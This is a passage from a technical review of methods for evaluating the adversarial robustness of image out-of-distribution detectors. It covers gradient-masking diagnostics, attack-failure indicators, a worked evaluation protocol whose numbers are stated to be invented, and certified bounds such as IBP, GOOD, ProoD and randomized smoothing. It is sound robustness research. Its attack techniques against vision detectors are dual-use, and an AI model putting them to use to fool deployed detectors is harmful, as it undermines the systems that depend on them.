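A one-step attack on an outlier $x$ computes the gradient $g$ of the detection score once and moves to $x + \epsilon\, g/\|g\|_2$. If this reaches a higher score than PGD does, PGD has probably got stuck or used the wrong step size.

A one-step attack that lowers accuracy far less than PGD can also be a sign of misleading gradients. One of Gomes's classifiers, trained on one-step attacks, had 77.0% accuracy under such an attack and 0.0% under PGD. Its loss rose steeply near each image and then fell again, so the first gradient pointed in a poor direction. A classifier trained with PGD had 35.0% accuracy under the one-step attack and 29.5% under PGD.

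Comparing one-step and iterative attacks misses any fault that stops both. If the gradient at the outlier is zero, neither attack changes the input and their scores tie. The comparison can also miss the effect of randomness in the detector. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) treats the weakness of its one-step attack as evidence against gradient masking. But in most comparisons, averaging gradients over the detector's random image shifts, and approximating them where necessary, lowered the AUROC 5 to 10 points further than ordinary PGD did. Ordinary PGD had therefore passed the one-step check while overstating the detector's robustness.

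### Search without gradients

Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, repeatedly changes a randomly placed square of the image and keeps the change if it helps the attack. In *Square Attack* (2019), a single run with a budget of 10,000 queries per image brought accuracy close to zero on a model whose masked gradients had made PGD fail.

For a detector, the search should keep changes that raise the detection score. Lyons Keenan and colleagues adapted Square Attack to HALO, but their version keeps changes that lower the entropy of the class probabilities. Lowering the entropy does not always raise the softmax confidence, which they used as the detection score. They also tested HALO on perturbations made for ATD. The table shows the AUROC in per cent on CIFAR-10, with only the outliers attacked.

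| Outliers | No attack | PGD on HALO | Square Attack | Transferred from ATD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 85.7 | 67.9 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
| House numbers | 95.0 | 81.7 | 89.7 | 90.4 |

PGD is the strongest attack in both rows, as expected when gradients are useful. But Square Attack ran for only 1,000 iterations, and such a short search could do worse than PGD even if PGD had missed much stronger adversarial examples. The averages also don't show whether Square Attack did better than PGD on particular outliers.

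The result may not carry over to another HALO network either. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) compared classifiers trained with identical settings but different random seeds. Some looked much more robust under ten-step PGD than under AutoAttack, mainly because Square Attack found adversarial examples that PGD missed. Others did not. HALO's loss is modelled on the TRADES loss, so an evaluator should repeat this check for every trained network.

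A gradient-free search can also show that a model is less robust than it looks, even when the model passes the unlimited-budget test. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, studied digit classifiers trained with added noise to protect the privacy of the training data. A gradient-based attack with no budget limit fooled three of these classifiers on every image, but it needed larger perturbations than for an ordinary network, so the three looked more robust. Boenisch and colleagues then ran the Boundary Attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original while keeping the label wrong. At a budget of 1, it fooled the three classifiers on 81% to 95% of images and the ordinary network on 19%. Most of the three classifiers' gradients were zero, and the rest were extremely large.

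Against a detector, the Boundary Attack could start from an in-distribution image and move towards the outlier while keeping the score above the threshold. It would measure the false positive rate at that threshold more directly than it would measure the AUROC.

Black-box attacks can also miss problems. Gomes also attacked Feature Scatter with SPSA, which estimates a gradient by comparing outputs at randomly chosen nearby points. Accuracy under SPSA was 67.0%, almost the same as under PGD, so SPSA missed the problem that AutoAttack revealed.

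### Perturbations from another model

A transfer attack perturbs outliers to fool a second detector, then gives them to the detector under test. Bitterwolf and colleagues used this kind of attack to show that CEDA was less robust than it had seemed.

A transfer attack may fail simply because the two detectors rely on different features. HALO and ATD have different designs, and perturbations made for either one were much less effective on the other. Perturbations made for a second copy of HALO, trained from another seed, would have been a more demanding test of HALO.

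### Random samples, more steps and more starts

Athalye and colleagues suggest sampling at least 100,000 random points in the perturbation ball. If any of them beats the gradient attack, the attack is badly flawed. Finding none is very weak evidence that the attack works when the input has 3,072 dimensions. If the score is roughly linear, a typical random perturbation changes it only 1/55.4 as much as the best possible perturbation does. The best of 100,000 random perturbations changes it about 4.4 times as much as a typical one, or 8% of the best possible change.

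Extra steps don't help an attack whose gradient is zero, and restarts help only if some of them land outside the flat region.

Rounding can also produce zero gradients. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found them in classifiers that were trained on voting data and often gave one class a probability of exactly 1. On one network, the success rate of self-adjusting PGD did not rise steadily with the budget. A modified loss solved the problem. An OOD detector that passes a raw score $s$ through a sigmoid has the same weakness. At $s = -110$, the sigmoid's derivative is about $10^{-48}$, which single precision rounds to zero. The attacker can avoid this by maximising $s$ directly, because the sigmoid does not change how images are ranked.

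### Six indicators of a failed attack

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) provided a checklist of common evaluation errors, but 13 defences published afterwards still had inflated robustness figures. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues therefore tried to automate part of the checking in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021). Their six indicators mostly use information that the attack already produces.

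| Indicator | When it triggers | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | Substitute a usable derivative for the faulty component |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by at least 10% on average within an L2 distance of 0.001 | Average over random draws |
| Silent success | The final image fails, but an earlier one in the run succeeded | Return the best image |
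| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or a larger step size |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools a simplified copy of the model but not the model itself | Include every component in the attack's loss |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails with no budget limit | Change the loss |

The evaluator checks the first two on a few inputs before running the full attack, because either fault would waste the computation. The evaluator checks the next three after the run. The last is the budget test, which Pintor and colleagues use if the attack still fails and nothing else explains why.

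The PGD implementations in four popular software libraries had the silent success bug, returning the last image instead of the best one.

Pintor and colleagues tested more than 15 models for images, audio and malware. Seven were published image defences, each attacked on 100 test images. The original evaluations of all seven triggered at least one indicator, and the fixes reduced the defences' accuracy from between 32% and 95% to at most 9%. An undefended network and an adversarially trained one, both soundly evaluated, triggered none.

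Two of the seven defences reject suspicious inputs, which makes them the closest to OOD detectors. The fixes reduced the accuracy of one from 77% to 1% and of the other from 75% to 3%. On the first defence, AutoAttack's two PGD versions, which use different losses, left accuracies of 3% and 68%. An automatic attack can therefore fail badly on a detector if the attack's loss doesn't suit the detector's score.

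Six further image classifiers, most of them from a public robustness benchmark, triggered only the unconstrained indicator. Pintor and colleagues concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable, which seems too strong. They ran this indicator on only ten images per model, and when Gomes tested defences from three of the same papers, PGD without a budget limit succeeded on every image. In Gomes's tests at 8/255, the PGD and AutoAttack results also differed by at most four points. Whether the indicator triggers seems to depend on how the evaluator runs the unlimited attack.

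The indicators need some changes for OOD detectors:

- A zero gradient may be correct, because training aims to make the score flat around outliers. Substituting a derivative doesn't help if all the units in a layer are inactive, so the attack needs new starting points.
- The instability measure divides by the loss at the original image. A detection score can be close to zero, which would make a harmless change look enormous. Dividing by the gap to the threshold avoids this.
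- Silent success means that an earlier image in the run had a higher detection score than the last one.
- To check for incomplete optimisation, the evaluator tracks the highest score so far. An attack that never moved has a perfectly flat curve, so this check alone would pass it.
- Transfer failure includes an attack that improves its own objective without raising the detection score, such as one that maximises the cross-entropy to uniform against an energy detector.

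### Measuring masking on a scale

Most of these checks give a yes or no, but Gomes wanted to measure how badly a network masks its gradients. Of the measures tested, the two that worked best both use cosine similarity. The first compares the perturbations that a one-step attack and PGD produce for the same image. The second compares PGD's perturbations at successive steps and takes the average. Both are high when the first gradient already points in roughly the right direction. The table shows the first measure at 8/255, with accuracies in per cent.

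| Classifier | PGD accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.06 |
| Trained on one-step attacks at 16/255 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.07 |
| Trained on PGD at 8/255 | 29.5 | 27.5 | 0.72 |
| Feature Scatter | 67.5 | 39.0 | 0.48 |

The nine published defences that showed no other signs of masking scored between 0.65 and 0.77. Feature Scatter's score stands out from these, even though PGD, SPSA and the unlimited attack had all failed to detect its masking. But the ordinary network scores as low as the worst masked one because its loss surface is also highly curved, so a low score is suspicious only if the network also appears robust.

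Gomes validated the measures partly by how well they tracked the difference between a network's accuracy under one-step attacks and its accuracy under PGD. This is somewhat circular for a measure that compares the same two attacks. The measures' values also depend on the network's architecture, so an evaluator needs a trustworthy network with the same architecture for comparison.

No one seems to have calibrated these measures for OOD detectors, where low values may be harder to interpret. If the score is almost flat around an outlier, the score's gradient may point in a nearly arbitrary direction even for a robust detector. The cosine is undefined where the gradient is zero, so the evaluator should count those outliers separately.

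A plot of the loss surface can reveal problems that a single number does not. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) plots the loss over a plane through an image, with one axis pointing towards a known adversarial example and the other in a random perpendicular direction. The surface was full of spikes and local minima, which is strong evidence that the defence's original evaluation was unreliable. Because the plot requires a known adversarial example, it is more useful for explaining why an earlier attack failed than for showing that no attack can succeed.

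### Planting a point for the attack to find

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) test the attack on a problem with a known solution. They keep all of a classifier's layers except the last. Around each test image, they sample points well inside the perturbation ball and at least one on its surface, then train a new last layer that separates the two groups perfectly, so every surface point is an adversarial example by construction. They then run the attack with its original settings and require it to succeed on at least 95% of images.

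The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. One of these attacks found an adversarial example for only 4% of images in the test. Freezing the network's normalisation statistics and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 increased this to 100%. The same changes reduced the defence's accuracy under attack from 60.15% to at most 1%.

For defences that detect attacks, Zimmermann and colleagues run the test twice, once with a planted point that escapes detection and once with one that triggers it. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version but should fail the other. One such attack scored 26% and 63% on the two versions. An attack that also targeted the detector scored 99% and reduced the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

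An OOD detector needs a simpler version of this test. The test starts from an outlier and uses a new last layer that gives the inner points a low score and the planted point a high one. The attack should then find a point with a high score.

The budget test does not check the parts it replaces, such as a saturated sigmoid at the output. It also skips any outlier whose inner and surface points have identical features, since no last layer could separate them. These may be the outliers whose gradients are zero, so the evaluator should report how many were skipped. The evaluator should also report how often random sampling finds a planted point, because a test that random sampling can pass is too easy.

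### Adaptive attacks in 2025 and 2026

Recent work puts more weight on attacking the complete detector. *Learning to Verify* (2026), which concerns detectors of adversarial examples, recommends attacking each detector directly, verifying the perturbation limits and reporting how often the attack succeeds. For an OOD detector, the evaluator could report the average outlier score before and after the attack and the share of outliers whose score did not change, so that readers can see if the attack had little effect on the scores.

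Evaluations apply these checks unevenly. For example, *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) attacks its detector through every component, using approximate derivatives where necessary, but its gradient-free check targets only the classifier's output, so it cannot reveal gradient masking in the detector.

Stoica and colleagues attacked their noise-smoothed detector, ROSS, with gradients averaged over the noise. This adaptive attack left the AUROC about 3 points higher than ordinary PGD on the underlying score, and black-box attacks did not reliably lower the AUROC either. They expected the averaging to add little because ROSS uses mild noise. But the adaptive attack targeted the complete detector and was still weaker than an attack on one of its parts, so it missed more effective adversarial inputs. Its failure is therefore not independent evidence of robustness, though it does support their decision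 to report the stronger PGD attack.

*Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review with an automated testing tool, finds no single procedure for detecting gradient masking that covers deterministic models, randomized ones, models that combine several kinds of data, and AI agents. The evaluator therefore has to choose checks that suit the detector.

### A worked protocol

Suppose a CIFAR-10 detector has an AUROC of 94% without an attack, and its developer claims 80% at an L2 radius of 1.0, based on 40-step PGD started from each unaltered outlier. An evaluator tests the same 1,000 outliers, keeps the highest-scoring image any attack has found for each, and recomputes the AUROC after every step. The detector and all the numbers in this example are invented.

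1. The evaluator repeats the developer's attack on the detection score itself, checks that no perturbation is longer than 1.0 and keeps the best image from each run. The AUROC is 79.8%, so the claim is reproducible. A much lower figure would have refuted it immediately.
2. Scoring each outlier twice gives identical results, so there is no randomness to average over. The gradient is exactly zero at 240 outliers. The developer's attack never moved these images, so it provides no evidence about them. If the two scores had differed, every later attack would need averaged gradients.
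3. A one-step attack gives an AUROC of 87.5% by itself and beats PGD on four outliers, which lowers the combined AUROC to 79.7%. PGD is working normally where it has a gradient. If the one-step attack had won on hundreds of outliers, PGD's step size would need attention first.
4. With 400 steps instead of 40, the AUROC falls to 79.5%. The original attack had nearly converged, though perhaps to local maxima. A drop of several points would have meant that it stopped too early.
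5. Ten new starting points, including a low-contrast version of each outlier, free 150 of the 240 stuck images. The AUROC falls to 72.0%, which refutes the claim. If none had moved, the score might have been flat throughout the ball, or the new starts might all have landed in flat regions.
6. Square Attack, with 10,000 queries per outlier, gives only 81.0% by itself but finds higher scores for 110 outliers. The combined AUROC is 68.3%. The gradient attack was still missing better points. If Square Attack had found nothing new, that would have been mild evidence in the detector's favour.
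7. The evaluator attacks a second copy of the detector, trained from another seed, and restarts PGD from the resulting images. The AUROC falls to 67.4%. No change would have shown only that these particular perturbations did not help.
8. Sampling 100,000 random points around each outlier finds nothing better, which adds almost no information. A success would have meant that even the combined attack was poor.
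9. In the planted-point test, the developer's attack succeeds on 71% of the usable outliers, the combined attack on 98% and random sampling on 5%. The combined attack can therefore find at least some hidden points in this network. A low result would have cast doubt on the 67.4%, which could then be much too high.
10. A budget sweep with the combined attack falls steadily to zero. If it had levelled off above zero, the attack would need more work before anyone relied on the figure at radius 1.0.

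The worst-case AUROC on these outliers is at most 67.4%. If the AUROC had stayed above 79% and the last two checks had also passed, the claim would have survived a serious attempt to refute it, but 79% would still be only an upper bound on the worst-case AUROC.

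## Proved bounds on worst-case detection

An attack tests a limited number of points in the ball around an outlier and may miss a damaging one. A proof uses the network's weights to derive an upper bound on the score that holds everywhere in the ball. Missing gradients don't weaken this bound, because deriving it doesn't require a search for the worst point. In the earlier example of a score that is 0.1 almost everywhere but has a narrow peak of 0.9, PGD started on the flat part returns 0.1, whereas any valid upper bound must be at least 0.9.

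Proofs can underestimate a detector's robustness, whereas attacks can overestimate it. The proved upper bound on the detector's score may be far above the true maximum, so a low guaranteed AUROC can mean either that the detector is vulnerable or that the bound is loose.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest way to get an upper bound is interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces each pixel and unit value with a range. Under an L-infinity budget $\epsilon$, each pixel value $x_i$ becomes the range from $x_i-\epsilon$ to $x_i+\epsilon$. To find the top of a unit's range, IBP takes the upper end of every input with a positive weight and the lower end of every input with a negative weight. To find the bottom, it does the reverse.

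Suppose a layer has two inputs, 0.5 and 0.4, and the budget is 0.1. The inputs then range from 0.4 to 0.6 and from 0.3 to 0.5. Let the layer have two units:

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2), \qquad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2).$$

The highest value of $z_1$ is 2 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.9, and the lowest is 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3. The range of $z_2$ is 0.7 to 1.1. The ReLUs change nothing because all the values are positive.

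If the next layer outputs the score $s = z_1 - z_2$, IBP gives it a ceiling of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. But in this region $s$ equals $x_1 - 2x_2$, which can't exceed 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The ceiling is valid but loose, because IBP used $x_1 = 0.6$ for the highest $z_1$ and $x_1 = 0.4$ for the lowest $z_2$, and $x_1$ can't have both values at once. This slack can build up from layer to layer.

IBP takes little compute because it carries only two numbers per unit through the network. Developers can also use ordinary training to adjust a network's weights so that its IBP ceilings are low.

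### GOOD

Bitterwolf and colleagues did this in GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection). Softmax confidence depends only on differences between logits, so Bitterwolf and colleagues use IBP to find a ceiling $D_{kl}$ on each difference $f_k - f_l$. Within the ball, the confidence is then at most

$$\max_k \frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{-D_{kl}}}, \qquad D_{kk} = 0.$$

If no two logits of a ten-class classifier differ by more than 1, its confidence can't exceed $1/(1+9e^{-1})$, or 23%. If they can differ by up to 5, the limit is 94%. A GOOD model trained on CIFAR-10 has a proved confidence limit of 22.7% on every image within an L-infinity distance of 0.01 from one photograph of a chimpanzee.

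The training loss is the usual classification loss plus a penalty on $D$, the largest of the bounds $D_{kl}$ around each training outlier. Early in training, these bounds can be several orders of magnitude larger than the classification loss, so the penalty uses a logarithm, $\log(1 + D^2/2)$, and the perturbation budget grows gradually from zero.

On CIFAR-10, penalising every outlier in this way damages ordinary detection. The training outliers come from 80 Million Tiny Images, which still contains some pictures of CIFAR-10 classes after filtering. A network can only guarantee low confidence on those pictures by lowering its confidence on CIFAR-10 images too. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore apply the worst-case penalty only to the outliers in each batch with the lowest ceilings, and penalise the rest without perturbation. The table shows the effect of this choice for CIFAR-10 detectors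 tested on CIFAR-100 outliers. The last three columns give AUROC in per cent.

| Outliers with worst-case penalty | Accuracy | No attack | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88.5 | 90.3 | 32.4 | 11.8 |
| 60% | 90.2 | 88.6 | 42.6 | 34.9 |
| 80% | 90.1 | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| 100% | 90.1 | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

There is little conflict when the in-distribution data are house numbers, which look unlike most other images. With the penalty on all outliers and a budget of 0.03, the guaranteed AUROC is 97.3% against CIFAR-100 and higher against the other outlier sets in the main comparison.

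The penalty itself barely lowers accuracy. An ordinary network with the same design also reaches 90.1% on CIFAR-10. GOOD loses accuracy because it has to use a fairly shallow network, since IBP's upper bounds become too loose in deep ones. The deeper ResNet-18 that Meinke and colleagues use reaches 95.0% with ordinary training. They also tried to train GOOD on CIFAR-100 with the original code and settings, but its accuracy stayed below 25%.

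### ProoD

ProoD avoids this restriction by using two networks. A small discriminator estimates the probability $p(i\,|\,x)$ that an input is in-distribution, and a classifier of any design gives class probabilities $p(y\,|\,x,i)$ on the assumption that it is. If the input is an outlier, the model treats all $K$ classes as equally likely. The combined probability of class $y$ is

$$p(y\,|\,x) = p(y\,|\,x,i)\,p(i\,|\,x) + \frac{1}{K}\big(1 - p(i\,|\,x)\big).$$

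The largest of these probabilities is the detection score. No probability exceeds 1, so replacing $p(y\,|\,x,i)$ with 1 gives a limit that doesn't depend on the classifier:

$$\max_{x'} \max_y\, p(y\,|\,x') \;\le\; \frac{K-1}{K}\,\max_{x'} p(i\,|\,x') + \frac{1}{K},$$

where $x'$ ranges over the ball around the outlier. If IBP shows that the discriminator's output stays below 0.2 in the ball, then with ten classes the confidence stays below 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28, even if the attacker fools the classifier completely.

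Only the discriminator has to be shallow, because no other part of the model needs a proof. It has five layers with weights, and Meinke and colleagues train it to give high outputs on in-distribution images and low IBP upper bounds on its output around outliers. They then fix its weights and train the classifier with outlier exposure applied to the combined output. They also tried adding the discriminator to a classifier already trained with outlier exposure. This gave weaker guarantees, for example 50.1% instead of 57.5% on flowers for their ImageNet model, but it would suit a deployed system whose operators don't want to retrain it.

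Training weights inliers and outliers equally, so the discriminator's output is low for many in-distribution images. Meinke and colleagues compensate by adding a constant $\Delta$ to its logit before training the classifier. For CIFAR-10, they chose $\Delta = 3$, which corresponds to assuming that in-distribution inputs are about 20 times as common as outliers. The shift improves ordinary detection but weakens the limit on confidence. In the example, it raises the upper limit on the discriminator's output from 0.2 to 0.83 and the confidence limit from 28% to 85%.

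ProoD's guarantee far from the training data comes from requiring every weight in the discriminator's last layer to be negative. The ReLU outputs that feed this layer are never negative, so if any of them keeps growing as the input moves away, the discriminator's logit falls without limit and the confidence tends to $1/K$.

### Guaranteed and adversarial AUROC

The next table shows ProoD's AUROC in per cent at an L-infinity budget of 0.01. Restricted ImageNet consists of the ImageNet photographs of nine types of animal.

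| Training data | Outliers | No attack | Guaranteed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.8 | 46.1 | 46.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 98.3 | 53.3 | 54.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 100.0 | 58.3 | 59.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothed noise | 99.9 | 38.2 | 38.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 76.6 | 17.3 | 17.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 91.5 | 19.7 | 19.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classrooms | 100.0 | 22.5 | 23.1 |
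| CIFAR-100 | Smoothed noise | 98.9 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 96.9 | 57.5 | 58.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Aircraft | 99.8 | 67.4 | 67.9 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Cars | 99.9 | 65.7 | 66.2 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Smoothed noise | 98.6 | 52.7 | 53.5 |

ProoD's accuracy is within 0.2 points of outlier exposure's on all three datasets. Its guarantees are moderate on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet and weak on CIFAR-100, but undefended detectors score close to zero under the same attack.

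The worst-case AUROC lies between the last two columns, which differ by at most 1.4 points. Even a perfect attack could lower the adversarial AUROC on these outliers by no more than that. Meinke and colleagues' attack was therefore nearly as strong as possible here, which checks on the attack alone could not establish.

A proved bound can also establish that one detector is more robust than another. On CIFAR-100 outliers, ProoD's guaranteed AUROC of 46.1% is higher than the adversarial AUROC of the retrained ATOM (21.7%) and ACET (4.0%) models, and no future attack can reverse that order. The released ACET model scored 80.5% under attack but has no proved bound, so it is unknown whether its worst-case AUROC is higher or lower than ProoD's.

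Despite this small gap, the same attack may be weak against other models, or even against ProoD on other outliers. On uniform noise, the CIFAR-10 model has a guaranteed AUROC of 35.0% and an adversarial AUROC of 94.7%. The discriminator alone scores 46.7% on both measures, so its bounds are tight on this noise. The full model's large gap must therefore come mostly from the other step in the proof, which assumes that the attacker can make the classifier completely certain. Either the classifier resists attacks that start from noise, or the attack was too weak to fool it.

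Meinke and colleagues also combined their discriminator with an adversarially trained classifier, which is hard to fool. With house numbers as the out-of-distribution data, the combination had an adversarial AUROC of 84.5% but a guaranteed AUROC of only 17.9%. The narrow gaps in the table therefore arise partly because the ordinary classifier is weak. Once an attack has fooled it completely, only the discriminator still provides protection, and IBP bounds the discriminator's output accurately.

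### Where the guarantee stops

ProoD's proof covers altered outliers only. An attacker can still alter an in-distribution image so that the detector flags it.

As with the house numbers discussed earlier, the proof gives no useful limit on the false positive rate, because the guaranteed upper bound on FPR95 is at least 99.9% for all 12 pairs in the table. The discriminator alone does somewhat better, with bounds of about 64% to 68% on the three sets of photographs for Restricted ImageNet. These bounds are informative, but an operator would be unlikely to accept a detector that might miss two thirds of attacked outliers.

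The radius of 0.01 is small, but the guarantees weaken only gradually beyond it. At 8/255, about three times the radius used in training, the CIFAR-10 model's guaranteed AUROC is still 39.2% against CIFAR-100 and 50.2% against images of classrooms.

The guarantee shrinks much more for L2 attacks. An L2 attacker can put the whole perturbation into one pixel value, so a proof for changes of at most 0.01 per value covers every L2 perturbation only up to a length of 0.01. Augustin and colleagues use an L2 radius of 1.0 for outliers on CIFAR-10, which is a hundred times larger. Running IBP with wider ranges doesn't help, because any single value can change by up to 1.0 at that radius. Each range would have to include every possible pixel value, and the ceiling would have to hold for all possible images at once.

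### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives L2 guarantees without examining the network's weights. It replaces the score with its average over random noise:

$$\bar S(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[S(x + n)\big], \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Adding noise to an outlier produces a cloud of possible images. Moving the outlier by $\delta$ moves the cloud by the same amount, and if $\delta$ is short compared with $\sigma$, the two clouds overlap heavily. The average score over the cloud therefore can't change much, even if the underlying score changes sharply between nearby images.

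*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) made this precise for class labels. It asks which base classifier would be the worst, given only how often it predicts each class under the noise, and proves that the resulting L2 radius is the largest that anyone could guarantee from that information. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applied smoothing to the confidence instead of the label. For any score between 0 and 1, the same kind of argument gives

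$$\bar S(x+\delta) \;\le\; \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar S(x)\big) + \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\Big) \qquad \text{whenever } \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose an outlier has a smoothed score of 0.10 and the noise has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.25. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.25 can raise the score to at most 0.39. With a budget of 1.0, the limit is 0.997, which is too close to 1 to be useful. Raising $\sigma$ to 1.0 would bring that limit back to 0.39 if the smoothed score stayed at 0.10. But the noise's standard deviation would then equal the full range from black to white, and few detectors could recognise anything through it.

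The guarantee applies only to the smoothed detector, so the operator has to deploy that version. The evaluator can't compute the average exactly, so they estimate it from many noisy copies of the image and use an upper confidence limit. This leaves a small chance of error for each image.

Median smoothing uses the median of the noisy scores instead of their average. This suits unbounded scores such as energy, because a few enormous values could dominate the average. Suppose the noisy scores around $x$ stay below $t$ with probability $\Phi(\epsilon/\sigma)$. If the image moves by at most $\epsilon$, that probability is still at least $\Phi(0) = 1/2$, so the median at the new point is at most $t$.

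When $\epsilon = \sigma$, the ceiling is the 84th percentile of the noisy scores, which is easy to estimate. When $\epsilon = 4\sigma$, only about one noisy score in 32,000 lies above the ceiling, so an evaluator would need about 218,000 noisy copies of each outlier to estimate it with 99.9% confidence.

### Certified detectors that use smoothing

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) were among the first to apply smoothing certificates to OOD detection, in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*. They studied Dirichlet-based models, which predict a distribution over class probabilities and so can separate uncertainty caused by overlapping classes from uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs. Meinke and colleagues object that these models perform much worse than the best detectors even without an attack.

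*Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) smooths a detector of defective products. How far an attacker can move an image before the decision changes depends heavily on the threshold, so the paper combines certificates at many thresholds into a "certified AUC". It also warns that strong noise can hide the defects.

A denoiser can reduce this damage. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) introduces a detector called DISTRO. It adds noise to the input, removes the noise in a single step with a diffusion model trained to denoise images, and passes the result to ProoD's classifier. The discriminator still receives the original input, so ProoD's L-infinity proof still applies.

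On CIFAR-10, DISTRO and ProoD both had an AUROC of 98.7% without an attack, averaged over the outlier sets tested. Under an L-infinity attack of 0.01, the average fell to 83.2% for DISTRO and 64.2% for ProoD. The guaranteed AUROC was about 59.5% for both, so the proof doesn't confirm DISTRO's improvement under attack. DISTRO's true worst case could be anywhere between 59.5% and 83.2%.

There is some reason to doubt the strength of the attack. Franco and colleagues write that diffusion makes gradient estimates noisy and standard attacks much less effective, though they found that one denoising step added very little variation. For outliers, they reused the attack settings of Meinke and colleagues, which were designed for detectors without randomness and do not average gradients.

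Franco and colleagues also report a "guaranteed" L2 AUROC of 89.0% for DISTRO, but this figure is not a lower bound on the worst-case AUROC at any fixed radius. If $p$ is the smoothed confidence and is above one half, their theorem limits the confidence to

$$p + \sqrt{2/\pi}\;\Phi^{-1}(p) \qquad \text{for} \qquad \|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma$ set to 0.12, a smoothed confidence of 0.60 gives an upper limit of 0.80 within a radius of 0.03. A smoothed confidence of 0.90 gives a limit of 1.92, which is meaningless because a probability can't exceed 1. The radius differs from image to image, and the reported AUROC counts any radius above zero.

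A more serious problem is how Franco and colleagues treat low-confidence images. They assign an image a score of 0 when $p$ is at most one half, as it should be for most outliers. Their own proof bounds the slope of the smoothed confidence everywhere, even though they argue that the smoothness behind the theorem fails for these images. By the general formula above, an L2 attack of 0.05 could raise an outlier's smoothed confidence from 0.15 to almost 0.27, yet they count that outlier as 0 in their AUROC. They count confident in-distribution images at their inflated limits, such as 1.92, and both choices favour the detector.

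They acknowledge that their L2 and L-infinity figures aren't comparable and suggest requiring a minimum radius. A minimum radius wouldn't be enough if uncertified outliers still score 0. A valid version would fix $\epsilon$, score every outlier at its proved upper bound and leave the in-distribution scores unchanged.

They also list a guaranteed AUROC of 97.6% for a retrained ATOM model at an L-infinity budget of 0.01, but an adversarial AUROC of 62.8% at the same budget. The guarantee must be wrong, because the attack shows that the worst-case AUROC is at most 62.8%.

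### ROSS

ROSS, the 2026 detector of Stoica and colleagues, starts from median smoothing and adds a measure of how unstable the score is. It makes 25 noisy copies of an input, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and scores each copy with an existing detector. It then computes the median score $S_{\text{med}}$ and the median absolute deviation $m$, which is the typical distance of the scores from their median. Stoica and colleagues expect the scores of outliers to vary more under noise than those of in-distribution images. The final score is

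$$S_{\text{ROSS}} = \min(S_{95}, S_{\text{med}}) + \max(0,\, S_{\text{med}} - S_{95})\Big(1 + \frac{\lambda}{m}\Big),$$

where $S_{95}$ is the median score that 95% of held-out in-distribution images exceed, and $\lambda$ is 0.05.

Suppose $S_{95}$ is 5. An input with a median of 7 scores 8 if $m$ is 0.1, but only 7.2 if $m$ is 0.5. An input with a median of 4 scores 4 however stable it is. This condition is necessary because some outliers get low but very stable scores, and a bonus for stability alone would make them look in-distribution.

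An input scores above $S_{95}$ exactly when its median does, so the instability term can't change any decision at that threshold, only the ranking of inputs above it. Stoica and colleagues nevertheless report that the term lowers the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 53.8% to 45.8% when the underlying score is GEN, a form of entropy. Under the formula, this is possible only if the test used a threshold higher than $S_{95}$.

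Stoica and colleagues tested ROSS's robustness but did not prove it. They attacked it with 40 steps of L-infinity PGD, mostly aimed at the underlying score. The table gives average AUROC (%) on CIFAR-10 when the attack alters the outliers. The fDBD score estimates how far an input is from the boundaries between classes.

| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 57.8 | 25.1 | 3.8 |
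| ROSS with softmax confidence | 77.7 | 70.0 | 52.7 |
| fDBD | 69.5 | 43.5 | 17.9 |
| ROSS with fDBD | 81.0 | 74.6 | 58.8 |

These are adversarial AUROCs, measured under particular attacks, so the true worst case may be lower. An attack that raises the clean image's score doesn't necessarily raise the median score over its noisy copies, and the adaptive attack that Stoica and colleagues tried was even weaker.

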